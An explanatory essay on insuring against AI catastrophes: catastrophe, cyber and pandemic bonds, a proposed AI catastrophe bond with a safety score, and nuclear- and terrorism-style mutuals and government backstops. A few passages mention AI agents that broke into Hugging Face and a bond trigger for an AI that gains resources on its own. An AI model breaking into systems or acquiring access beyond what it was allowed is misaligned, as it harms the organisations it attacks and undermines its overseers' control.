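Outside investors already put up capital to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes by buying catastrophe bonds. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that frontier developers issue similar bonds to cover disasters their AI models cause. Cyberattacks and pandemics are the closest risks to AI disasters that investors have covered this way, and the bonds for both show how hard it is to write the terms.

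### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose the cedent with the $300 million layer above $200 million wants to buy that cover from investors instead of a reinsurer. As the bond's sponsor, it sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company, often based in Bermuda, that exists only for this deal. The vehicle sells $300 million of notes to investors and signs a reinsurance contract with the sponsor. It holds the investors' money as collateral in safe assets such as short-term government debt.

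Each year, the investors receive a coupon made up of the interest on the collateral, which at 4% would be $12 million, and a spread, which the sponsor pays like a reinsurance premium. The average spread on new bonds was 2.29 times their expected loss in the second quarter of 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). At that multiple, the sponsor would pay 8%, or $24 million a year, for this layer, which has an expected loss of 3.5%. In a year without a disaster, the investors would collect $36 million, or 12% of their money.

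The trigger is the contractual condition that releases the collateral to the sponsor. If a storm costs the sponsor $400 million, the vehicle pays the sponsor $200 million and returns the other $100 million to the investors when the bond matures. If the storm costs $500 million or more, the sponsor receives the full $300 million. If no storm reaches the layer, the investors get all of it back at maturity, typically after about three years.

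The sponsor doesn't have to worry about whether a reinsurer can pay, because the money is already set aside. But full collateral is expensive. A reinsurer with $5 billion could back all ten of the coastal insurers in the earlier example, while ten bonds would need $50 billion. Investors can reduce their risk by buying a little of each bond, but the bonds still tie up the full $50 billion.

### Three kinds of trigger

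The sponsor wants a payment that matches its losses, while investors want one the sponsor can't influence. The choice of trigger also affects how soon the money arrives.

| Trigger | What releases the money | Usual wait | Basis risk | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own losses | Months or years, while it settles claims | Low | Which claims belong to the event |
| Industry index | An independent estimate of all insurers' losses | Months | Moderate | Few, once the estimate is final |
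| Parametric | A measurement, such as a storm's air pressure | Weeks | High | Few, if the measurement is clear |

Basis risk is the risk that a payout differs from the loss it was meant to cover. Suppose the sponsor has a tenth of the market and its bond pays according to an index of industry losses. The bond pays nothing until the industry has lost $2 billion, and the payment then rises steadily to the full $300 million at $5 billion. After a $4 billion storm, it pays $200 million. If the sponsor bears a tenth of the damage, or $400 million, the payout exactly covers its losses above the first $200 million. If the houses it insures were in the worst of the storm and it lost $600 million, it gets $100 million less than the full $300 million it would have received from a bond tied to its own losses. If it lost only $50 million, it still gets $200 million.

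Sponsors mostly prefer indemnity triggers, which accounted for 81% of the money raised in the first half of 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market records that were broken in H1 2026* (2026). The insurer Allianz instead chose an industry index trigger for a €250 million bond covering European windstorms from 2024 to 2026.

Jamaica's bond shows how fast a parametric trigger can be. Hurricane Melissa struck the island in October 2025. The World Bank (2025) announced that by 7 November the modelling firm AIR had checked the storm's path and central pressure against the contract and concluded that Jamaica was due the full $150 million. Because the payout depended on these measurements, nobody had to inspect houses. But if the pressure had stayed just above the threshold, the government could have received nothing for much the same damage.

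### The market and its losses

Outstanding catastrophe bonds were worth $65.6 billion at the end of June 2026. By late November, the total was $67.6 billion, including $22 billion sold during the year, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. That total is about a twelfth of reinsurers' capital.

Spreads have fallen along with reinsurance prices. New bonds paid an average spread of 6.63% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 7.23% a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2023, spreads averaged 4.82 times expected loss, more than twice the multiple in the same quarter of 2026.

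Investors in catastrophe bonds have rarely lost much. Before Jamaica, the last weather bonds to lose all their principal were several hit by Hurricane Ian in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025). Swiss Re's catastrophe bond index returned 11.4% in 2025 and 61% in total since 2021, with its only significant fall in that period caused by Ian, according to *Record $24.7B ILS Issuance Drives 2025 Market Growth*. After losing $150 million in Jamaica, investors still bought a larger bond of $200 million from the island in May 2026, the World Bank (2026) reported.

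This record doesn't include the most damaging kind of disaster, one that wipes out many bonds at once. About 81% of the money raised in the second quarter of 2026 covers US risks, mainly storms, so a single enormous Florida hurricane could do this.

### Cyber bonds

Cyber bonds are the closest thing to an AI bond that investors have bought. The insurer Beazley sold the first ones privately in 2023. *Catalysing cyber risk transfer to capital markets* (Pain, 2024) lists the deals up to September 2024, and Artemis records the later ones.

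| Sponsor | Bonds | Sizes, in millions of dollars | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIS | Long Walk Re, 2023 | 75 | Indemnity |
| Chubb | East Lane Re VII, 2023 and 2025 | 150 and 150 | Indemnity in 2023; losses added up across events in 2025 |
| Swiss Re | Matterhorn Re, 2023 | 50 | Industry index |
| Beazley | PoleStar Re, four bonds, 2023 to 2025 | 140, 160, 210 and 300 | Indemnity |
| Hannover Re | Cumulus Re, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 13.75, 20 and 35 | Parametric |

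At the end of 2025, $1.235 billion of these bonds was outstanding, excluding Hannover Re's small private deals. Trout and colleagues estimate that bonds provide about 0.5% of cyber cover.

None of them appears to have paid out so far, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. The riskiest part of Beazley's $300 million bond had a modelled 2.33% yearly chance of a payout. Even if the true yearly chance of a cyber catastrophe large enough to trigger these bonds were 10%, there would be a 73% chance of three years without one.

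Beazley's bond also shows what investors charge for an unfamiliar risk. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) lists the terms of the bond's three classes.

| Class | Losses at which it starts to pay | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $600 million | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $500 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

High multiples can mislead when the expected loss is small, as with USAA's bond in 1997. But the cyber bonds' spread above expected loss is also high, between 6.2 and 8.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.7 for all new bonds in the second quarter of 2026. The rating agency AM Best calls the difference a novelty premium. The premium has shrunk since 2024, when Beazley's two bonds had multiples of 10.5 to 11.3, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. AM Best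 thinks part of the fall may have come from Beazley and Chubb telling investors more about their policies and models.

Pain interviewed sponsors, investors and brokers and found two other worries that would apply to AI. Contracts differ in how they define a cyber event and what they exclude, so investors can't be sure what they are covering. Investors also fear that a large attack would hit many companies at once and bring down the price of the investors' other assets.

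Hannover Re's Cumulus Re bonds avoid much of the argument over definitions by covering one measurable event, a cloud outage. According to Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* (2026), the earlier bonds would have paid out if named cloud services in certain American regions had failed for more than 24 hours. The firm Parametrix monitors the services and decides whether an outage qualifies. Investors in the 2026 bond paid 93 cents for each dollar they will get back after a year if no outage qualifies, and they receive no coupon.

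The bonds of 2024 and 2025 both expired without paying, according to Insurance Business' *Parametrix issues largest Cumulus Re cat bond for cloud risks*. The CrowdStrike outage happened about three months into the first bond's term, but it crashed customers' own computers, while the bond covered failures at cloud providers. The contract was not at fault, because Hannover Re had bought protection against a different accident. Still, the case shows how easily a precise trigger for a technological disaster can miss the one that occurs.

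### The pandemic bond

Life insurers can protect themselves against a jump in deaths with mortality bonds, which pay if the death rate in a chosen population rises far above normal. Swiss Re sponsored the first in 2003. The World Bank's pandemic bonds of 2017 were instead meant to get money to poor countries early in an outbreak.

According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), investors bought $320 million of bonds, and insurers provided another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that pay on the same conditions. The scheme could pay at most $195.84 million for a coronavirus, made up of all $150 million in the riskier class and a sixth of the $275 million in the safer one.

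No money could be paid out until at least 12 weeks after an outbreak began. The outbreak also had to have caused at least 250 cases and 250 deaths, with at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and laboratories had to have confirmed more than a fifth of the cases. Cases also had to be growing exponentially in the poorer countries that borrow from the World Bank.

The World Bank dated the start of Covid-19 to 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended in late March. By 22 March, the World Health Organization had counted 292,142 cases and 12,784 deaths, according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* (2020). The outbreak still had not met the growth test. On 9 April, the World Bank announced that AIR had found growth in the eligible countries too slow. More than 100,000 people had died by the time Gulf Times reported the decision. A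 week after the announcement, AIR found that the outbreak had met the test. According to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, the insurers' money arrived on 24 April and the bondholders' on 15 May, more than 19 weeks after the official start.

The World Bank's defence is that the money reached the poorest countries early in their own outbreaks, since they had only 4,653 known cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the scheme paid. Donors' premiums had also come to only $107.2 million, and the payout was $195.84 million. But 64 countries shared the payout, an average of about $3 million each, and the last transfers were not completed until September. The World Bank didn't renew the cover when it ran out in July 2020.

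Each test had a sensible purpose. The growth test, for example, kept investors from paying for an outbreak that was already dying down, which presumably made the cover cheaper. But it relied on counts of confirmed cases from countries that could test few people. Air pressure in a hurricane is much easier to measure, which is a large part of why Jamaica's money came much faster.

### Reti and Weil's proposal

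In Reti and Weil's version of the bond, a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind is the sponsor and pays the coupon. If the developer's AI causes a disaster that meets the trigger, the collateral goes towards the damages. Developers might buy such cover voluntarily because they already face lawsuits over harm from their chatbots. Regulators could also make it a condition of a licence, much as they require cover for nuclear plants.

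The most original part of Reti and Weil's plan is a safety score called the Catastrophic Risk Index. Independent assessors would rate each developer's safeguards, and the rating would set a surcharge on the coupon the developer pays. A developer with weaker safeguards would pay more for the same cover, so the bond would give developers a reason to become safer as well as a way to pay victims.

They calculate the yearly cost as

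expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss).

With an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, the annual payment is 10% to 14% of the cover. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $357 million to $500 million of cover, which Reti and Weil round to $350 million to $500 million.

The formula adds the expected loss to a spread that already includes it. The proposal's multiples come from Artemis, which divides the whole spread by the expected loss. With an expected loss of 2%, a multiple of 4 to 6 therefore means a spread of 8% to 12%, and the same $50 million would support $417 to $625 million of cover. The error is harmless because it understates the cover. The proposed price is realistic if the risk really has an expected loss of 2%. It implies a multiple of 5 to 7 by the market's convention, and Class C of Beazley's cyber bond sold at 5.1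 with almost the same expected loss.

The 2% expected loss itself, equivalent to losing all the money about once in 50 years, is much harder to defend. Reti and Weil offer it as an estimate, without a model to support it. Carpenter and colleagues object that bond investors, like insurers, normally work from records of similar losses, which barely exist for AI. The riskiest bond of the second quarter of 2026, a Florida home insurer's, had an expected loss of 13.09% and paid a spread of 26%. If investors demanded the same spread for AI risk, $50 million would buy only $192 million of cover.

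A three-year term makes the estimate even less reliable because AI agents are improving so quickly. A reinsurer could raise its price after the first year, but bondholders could do so only if the safety score also accounted for the models' new capabilities.

### When technology shares fall too

Unlike a hurricane, an AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably also lower the share prices of AI companies, which make up a large part of most investors' portfolios. Reti and Weil accept this and suggest that investors who buy the bond could also bet against technology shares.

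That hedge could easily cost more than the bond earns. Suppose an investor holds $10 million of AI bonds and expects AI shares to fall 30% in a disaster. To make up for losing the $10 million, the investor would have to sell short about $33 million of those shares, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the shares rose 20% in a year, the investor would lose $6.7 million on them and earn at most $1.4 million from the developer's payments. Options would limit that loss, but they also cost money every year.

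Correlation probably wouldn't stop investors from buying AI catastrophe bonds. Investors in cyber bonds have a similar worry about correlation, but they have bought more than a billion dollars of them in exchange for high returns. An AI developer should expect to pay investors something extra for the same reason.

### What developers know and investors don't

A developer sees its models' failures long before outsiders do. After Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, OpenAI took five days to acknowledge that its own models were responsible. During those five days, anyone who knew of OpenAI's role could have sold a catastrophe bond on OpenAI to an uninformed buyer.

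Trout and colleagues consider this gap in knowledge a basic limit on AI bonds. Somebody still has to assess the developer and put numbers on the risk before investors will buy, and that work is expensive. They conclude that bonds can't replace the setting of standards, underwriting and auditing. (Weil is also a contributor to their report, though its contributors don't necessarily agree with everything in it.)

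The objection is right, but Reti and Weil's plan does include audits. They want developers to disclose their risks and submit to outside auditors before selling a bond, and they count this as a benefit of the plan. AM Best's view that openness helped lower the price of cyber bonds supports them. The problem is who would pay for the audits. If properly assessing five developers cost $10 million a year, it would add a fifth to the $50 million of premiums. Beazley, by contrast, had to assess its customers anyway to sell them insurance.

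The safety score would need the same assessments. Reti and Weil suggest combining the work of groups that already test AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, into one index run by an industry consortium or a standards body. An industry consortium would be an odd choice, since its members would be scoring themselves. Developers would want generous scores because a better score means a smaller coupon. Investors would lose money if the score improved but the danger stayed the same, so they would want strict scores.

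There is at least one precedent for a bond that rewards risk reduction. In a resilience bond, investors accept less interest once the sponsor has finished protective works such as a sea wall (Resilience, *Hedging bets on catastrophe*, 2026). North Carolina's insurer of last resort sold a $600 million bond in February 2025 that rewards work to reduce damage before a storm. According to GARP (2025), the professional association for risk managers, this was the first bond of its kind, after several earlier attempts had failed. But engineers understand how a stronger roof reduces wind damage far better than anyone understands how a given safeguard changes the chance of an AI catastrophe.

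At the proposed size, even a perfect score would have little influence on a developer. One with $100 million of cover that improved its score enough to pay 10% a year instead of 14% would save $4 million a year, while Reti and Weil say that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. If a law made each developer carry $20 billion of cover, the same improvement would save it $800 million a year, enough to matter even to a very large company. But five developers would then need $100 billion of cover, about one and a half times the value of all the catastrophe bonds in the world.

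### Defining an AI disaster

Reti and Weil discuss three possible triggers for a payout: damages awarded by a court, a measurable event, and total AI losses across the industry. They expect issuers to try several in early bonds.

Their example of a measurable event is an AI system that gains access, on its own, to resources above some threshold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might well have met that condition, and the bond could have released hundreds of millions of dollars for an incident that did modest damage. The faulty update in the earlier example would do $20 billion of damage but would not trigger the bond, because the agents would place wrong orders and delete records using access their owners had given them.

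Court awards match the loss much more closely but take far longer. Merck needed six and a half years to settle its NotPetya claims. A three-year bond would have matured long before that, but the investors' money would have stayed in the vehicle until the case ended, and the sponsor would presumably have had to pay them for the wait. Companies also often settle out of court. If settlements counted, a developer could agree to pay too much, since the money would be the bondholders', so investors would want a say in each settlement.

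An index of AI losses across the industry avoids arguments over which company was to blame, but someone must still decide which losses AI caused. Studer of Marsh thinks this is often impossible. Reti and Weil acknowledge that a shared trigger weakens the incentive to be careful, because every developer's bond pays out when one developer fails. They hope the safety score would partly offset this.

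They suggest that the first bonds combine two triggers. A technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it. This would prevent a payout for a harmless incident, but the bond would still not pay out for the faulty update, and victims would still have to wait for the court. The pandemic bond had a similar delay because it paid out only after an outbreak had met all of its conditions.

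A mortality bond would cover an engineered pandemic without anyone having to prove that AI had helped to make the pathogen, because it would pay out whenever deaths rose far enough. But it would also pay out for natural pandemics, so most of the premium would cover risks unrelated to AI, and a developer that improved its safeguards would hardly change the price.

### Would a failed sale tell us anything?

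Reti and Weil argue that the bonds could be useful even if nobody bought them, because a failure to sell at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

A failed sale would be weak evidence that AI is very dangerous. Investors might refuse the bond because the trigger was vague, they already owned too many technology shares, or they hadn't had time to study an unfamiliar product. Suppose they would reject it 90% of the time if AI were very dangerous and 70% of the time if it weren't. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the sale should then raise their estimate that AI is very dangerous only from 50% to 56% after it failed.

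Bond sales can also slow for reasons unrelated to the level of risk. No insurer sold a large cyber bond in the first ten months of 2026. An executive at CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, told Artemis in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) that investors wanted more bonds than sponsors were offering. Sponsors offered few because ordinary reinsurance had become cheap. Beazley did not return to the market until 23 November, when it sought at least $200 million, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

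Even if the bonds sold, it would be unclear from the price how much investors expected to lose. A spread of 12% could mean that they expect to lose 2% a year and want six times that, or that they expect to lose 6% and want double. Differences between prices would be more useful. If two developers sold bonds with the same terms and one paid 14% and the other 10%, the extra charge for novelty would be roughly the same in both, and most of the gap would reflect what investors thought of the two companies. This comparison would require separate triggers for each developer, which would bring the arguments over blame that a shared index avoids. It would also require regular trading, and Pain found little of that even in the existing bonds.

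### Against a $100 billion loss

The proposed $350 to $500 million would cover at most 2.5% of the $20 billion in damage from the update, and at most 0.5% of the $100 billion in direct damage from the catastrophe that Trout and colleagues use as an example.

The developers hardly need cover of that size. Split equally among the five, $500 million would give each $100 million of cover, and Anthropic alone has about 1,300 times that on hand. Reti and Weil describe the figure as a floor and think the market could reach $3 to $5 billion within years if regulators required cover and investors gained confidence. That would be quick compared with cyber bonds, which took three years to pass $1 billion. Even then, the market would cover at most 5% of the larger loss.

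Investors have enough money to cover the whole $100 billion, which is about an eighth of one per cent of the world's $80 trillion of institutional capital. But at annual rates of 10% to 14%, the developers would pay $10 billion to $14 billion a year, not much less than the $16 billion that all the world's businesses pay for cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues therefore propose that bonds cover only part of the losses from AI catastrophes, alongside a mutual insurer owned by the developers and a government backstop.

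## Industry mutuals and government backstops

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, and a backstop is a government promise to pay losses beyond what private insurers cover. Most proposals for covering AI catastrophes combine the two. They borrow from American schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism, which private insurers also refused to cover alone.

### Why governments pay anyway

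Suppose an AI disaster does $100 billion of damage and the developer responsible has only $30 billion. The victims will ask the government for the other $70 billion and will probably get much of it. The government can't credibly promise to refuse, as Froot argued about natural disasters. Trout thinks the same is true of a promise to let a critical industry collapse (*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, 2024). The government therefore carries the risk whether or not it has agreed to.

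Companies that expect this help have less reason to be careful or to buy insurance, a problem economists call charity hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) mentions forms of help besides bailouts, such as emergency services, relief for victims, and cheap loans or government contracts that help an industry recover. Trout expects charity hazard among frontier developers if a disaster could be large enough to force the government to act and if the industry seems too important to lose. American administrations of both parties increasingly describe AI as vital to national security, so the industry may already seem that important.

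The government is less certain to rescue the developer itself. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the companies responsible received little charity, though they relied on the government's emergency response. After an AI disaster, voters might want the government to punish the industry instead of saving it. But the victims would still need help, and a bankrupt developer couldn't pay for it.

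### How a promise can help or harm

If the government is going to pay anyway, it may as well set the terms in advance. Whether this makes developers more careful depends on the terms.

Suppose the developer with $30 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing the $100 billion disaster. A safety programme that costs $400 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $500 million in damage a year, so it is worth having. But the developer can't lose more than $30 billion, so the programme would save it an average of only $150 million a year, and it has no financial reason to start one.

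| What the government does | What the programme saves the developer each year |
|---|---|
| Promises nothing, but pays the other $70 billion after a disaster | $150 million |
| Promises free cover for losses above $10 billion | $50 million |
| Sells full cover for a flat $1 billion a year | Nothing |
| Sells full cover at a price equal to the expected loss | $500 million |

Only the last arrangement saves the developer more than the programme costs. It is also the hardest to run, because the government must check that the developer has adopted the programme and estimate how much it reduces the risk. Trout suggests basing the price on expert surveys, an idea meant mainly for risks too large for any payout to cover.

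Governments have usually charged flat rates. When the United States sold indemnity to nuclear operators, it set each plant's fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. As Trout points out, an operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by running its plant more carefully.

Even free government cover can make companies more careful if they have to insure the smaller losses first. Suppose the government covered losses above $50 billion, but only for developers that bought private cover for everything below that at a price reflecting their risk. The safety programme would then save the developer $250 million a year. That is still less than the programme costs, but more than the developer would save without any government cover.

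### The American nuclear scheme

In the 1950s, insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. The scheme now has three layers.

| Layer | Size | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | About $500 million per site | Insurers, out of premiums that the operator pays each year |
| Shared industry cover | About $15 billion | All operators, after an accident |
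| Public money | No fixed amount | Taxpayers, if Congress agrees |

The second layer now comes to roughly $15 billion. In 2023, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the maximum operators can owe for an accident to about $158 million per reactor, and the United States has about 95 reactors. Trout and colleagues give a somewhat outdated figure of about $13 billion. Operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

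Insurers would pay the full cost of a $400 million accident. For a $5 billion accident, they would pay $500 million and the operators would owe the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million for every reactor in the country. The operator that caused the accident would pay the same amount per reactor as the others. A $100 billion accident would exhaust both layers and leave about $84.5 billion uncovered. The Act caps the industry's liability at those two layers and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the public for the rest.

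No accident has reached the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst in the history of American nuclear power, cost the liability insurers about $71 million.

The scheme also makes it easier to establish who must pay. After a serious release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its legal defences and becomes strictly liable, meaning victims don't have to prove that it was careless. Its insurance also pays if someone else is to blame, such as the reactor's builder. Insurers can therefore put all the cover they will sell into one policy per site, instead of dividing it among the operator, the builder and dozens of suppliers.

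Trout and colleagues consider the scheme a success, arguing that it gave insurers the confidence to enter the market and utilities the cover they needed to invest. They also note that the government has made a modest profit. Congress gradually replaced the government's original indemnity with the operators' shared layer. Although the private layer has grown in nominal terms, insurers now offer less cover per site after inflation than they did in 1957, when the layer was $60 million, or roughly $700 million in today's money.

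Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because operators pay nothing for the protection. The size of the subsidy depends on whether one counts only the expected losses or also the cost of the capital needed to cover them. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident somewhere in the country. The $84.5 billion above the cap then has an expected cost of about $8.5 million a year, less than $100,000 per reactor. But a private insurer would need $84.5 billion in capital to guarantee that it could pay. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year on that capital, the cover would cost another $4.2 billion a year, or about $44 million per reactor.

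The government's profit doesn't answer the critics. Anyone who sells cover against a rare disaster makes money until the disaster happens.

### The operators' own mutual

The utilities also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). It is separate from the three layers because it mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of long shutdowns. The liability insurance comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies.

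NEIL's members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute once led a utility to fire its chief executive and chief operating officer. The two had ignored the institute's warnings, so it took the unusual step of showing those warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. American Nuclear Insurers also charges less for plants that do well in its inspections.

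From 1975, every nuclear operator was liable for a share of any other operator's worst accidents, so they all had a reason to watch one another. But according to Trout, they set up no effective body to do so until after the Three Mile Island accident, when they also began paying premiums in advance. A premium due every year is harder to ignore than a liability that costs nothing until an accident. With only one case, though, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the premiums and how much from fear after the accident.

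### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Standard commercial policies covered terrorism before September 2001 (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). After the attacks, reinsurers refused to cover it and insurers began to exclude it. Many bank loans required borrowers to be fully insured, and borrowers could no longer comply. Trout and colleagues report that the lack of coverage grounded commercial aircraft and halted major construction projects.

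The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in November 2002, requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who can decline it. In return, the government pays part of the largest losses, but only if the Treasury secretary certifies that the event was an act of terrorism and, under the 2019 renewal, insured losses exceed $200 million.

Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the Act covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in such premiums and an attack costs it $700 million. It pays the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million. Neither the government nor insurers that have paid their deductibles owe anything for the part of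 a year's losses above $100 billion.

The government charges nothing in advance for this cover. After a moderate attack, it must recover 140% of what it paid through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country. In the example, it would pay $400 million and collect $560 million. Once total losses pass some tens of billions of dollars, the amount it must recover shrinks and can fall to zero.

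The Treasury has never certified an attack, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, so nobody knows how well the scheme would work. An AI scheme that depended on an official's decision would have the same uncertainty. An earlier House version of the latest renewal would have tightened the deadlines for certification, according to *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization* (Recamara, 2026).

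Congress meant the programme to be temporary but has renewed it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. The Senate passed another renewal by unanimous consent on 28 September 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House and Senate had at first disagreed about some of the thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). On 8 December, the House also passed the bill, which would extend the programme to 2034, and sent it to President Trump to sign (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

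The programme brought terrorism cover back. The broker Marsh found that 27% of large American businesses had it in 2003 and about 60% had it by 2006. Trout thinks this partly solves the problem of charity hazard, because insured businesses need less help from the government.

Trout cites research suggesting that the American programme has made insurers less careful than comparable programmes in other rich countries have. One would expect this, since the cover is free and an insurer's deductible depends on how much premium it collects. An insurer with most of its customers in a few Manhattan skyscrapers therefore pays no more for the government's protection than one whose customers are spread across Nebraska.

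CSIS notes that the programme already covers cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it might pay if a terrorist group used AI agents to attack a power grid. It would not pay for the faulty update that did $20 billion in damage, because nobody meant to cause harm.

### A nuclear-style scheme for AI

In the 2024 paper on nuclear liability, Trout proposes much the same rules for frontier AI developers. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to outsiders from events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. No other company would be liable, and every developer would have to carry insurance. The law would also cap each developer's liability, because unlimited cover would be prohibitively expensive. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, though it would probably make them scale back their work.

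The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues adds layers of cover, in which private insurance pays first, then the developers as a group, then the government. According to CSIS, the private layer would be roughly $500 million and the developers' layer in the low tens of billions. If the developers' layer were $20 billion, the scheme would divide three of the losses from earlier examples as follows, in billions of dollars.

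| Loss | Private layer | Developers together | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update, 20 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Larger disaster, 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 79.5 |
| Engineered pandemic, 1,600 | 0.5 | 20 | 1,579.5 |

The scheme would help most with losses of around $20 billion, where private insurance is scarce but the developers could pay. For the pandemic, almost all the money would come from the government, with the developers contributing just over 1%.

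The first row also assumes that the developer is liable for the whole $20 billion, although its contracts with customers now protect it from much of that liability. Trout's proposal covers only harm to outsiders, so lawmakers would also have to override those contracts.

The government could attach conditions to its backstop. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, more openness from developers, and contributions to the cost of dealing with AI disruptions. They also suggest that the government share summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which would help insurers judge dangers that no private company can test for.

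### A mutual for developers

Developers could cover their layer through a mutual. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion loss. A developer that insured itself would need to set aside $20 billion. If its investors wanted an extra 5% a year on that money, the capital would cost $1 billion a year, on top of an expected loss of $200 million. If the five shared a single $20 billion fund, each would pay $200 million a year for the capital and $200 million for the expected loss, a third of the cost of going alone. The fund would run short only if two or more developers had a disaster in the same year, which would happen about once in 1,000 years if the disasters were independent.

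They might not be, since the developers share some cloud companies and perhaps some weaknesses. Five members is also a very small pool.

A mutual's members could also lend it engineers, as nuclear utilities do for their industry's inspections. The mutual could fund safety research that no single developer wants to pay for because its rivals would benefit too. Trout and colleagues argue that mutuals have the best record of combining private oversight with sound finances.

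It is doubtful that this record would carry over to AI. When the nuclear utilities began inspecting one another, most had a local monopoly on selling electricity, so they had little to fear from showing their plants to other utilities' engineers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Each might suspect its rivals of using inspections to learn its secrets or slow it down, and antitrust law limits how closely they can cooperate.

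The mutual would also need to collect most of its money before a disaster. If the five developers paid for the $20 billion update afterwards, each would owe $3.9 billion. Anthropic, with about $131 billion on hand, could afford that today, but a disaster at one developer could frighten away the customers and investors of all five just as payment was due. Nuclear operators face less of this risk, since people still need electricity after an accident.

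### Building the backstop last

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, starting with a national database of AI incidents that would let insurers and the government estimate how often different failures occur. State regulators would then identify which losses businesses can no longer insure. Congress would need both steps before it could sensibly decide whether the country needs a backstop and how large it should be.

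CSIS prefers the nuclear scheme to the terrorism one as a model, because federal money would add to the industry's money instead of replacing it. It also wants the law to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides. Otherwise, it warns, lawsuits like the one over Merck's NotPetya claim could take up the first ten years.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. It would cost the government no money, but even an unused backstop can weaken a developer's incentive to invest in safety. In the earlier example, free cover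 above $10 billion cut the developer's gain from its safety programme by two-thirds, even in years without a disaster.

There is also a case for creating a backstop sooner, because the incident database would quickly fill with small failures but provide little evidence about a $100 billion disaster until one had happened. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress took over a year to pass a terrorism backstop, and businesses had to operate without one until then.

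CSIS discusses several American laws of 2026 and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress. As it describes them, none makes a developer buy insurance or commits the government to pay for a disaster. Illinois requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and both Illinois and New York require outside audits. Connecticut will license up to five organisations to verify AI systems in a voluntary trial from July 2027. The trial follows a design by Fathom, a nonprofit that also paid for the CSIS paper. The draft bill would make large developers submit to such checks every six months.

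China has done more to expand AI insurance. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines calling for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI. The aim is to speed up the use of AI, and CSIS mentions no plan to cover catastrophes.

### Would compulsory insurance make developers safer?

A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay, so the usual remedy is to make it buy insurance. If the premium reflects its risk, the company pays for that risk every year instead of leaving its victims to bear the losses. Trout cites the economist Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce environmental harm.

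The effect of an insurance requirement depends heavily on its details. Trout expects that if a law made thousands of AI companies carry $100 million of general liability cover, insurers would compete for the new customers, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims data instead of studying the risk. The largest developers would use captives.

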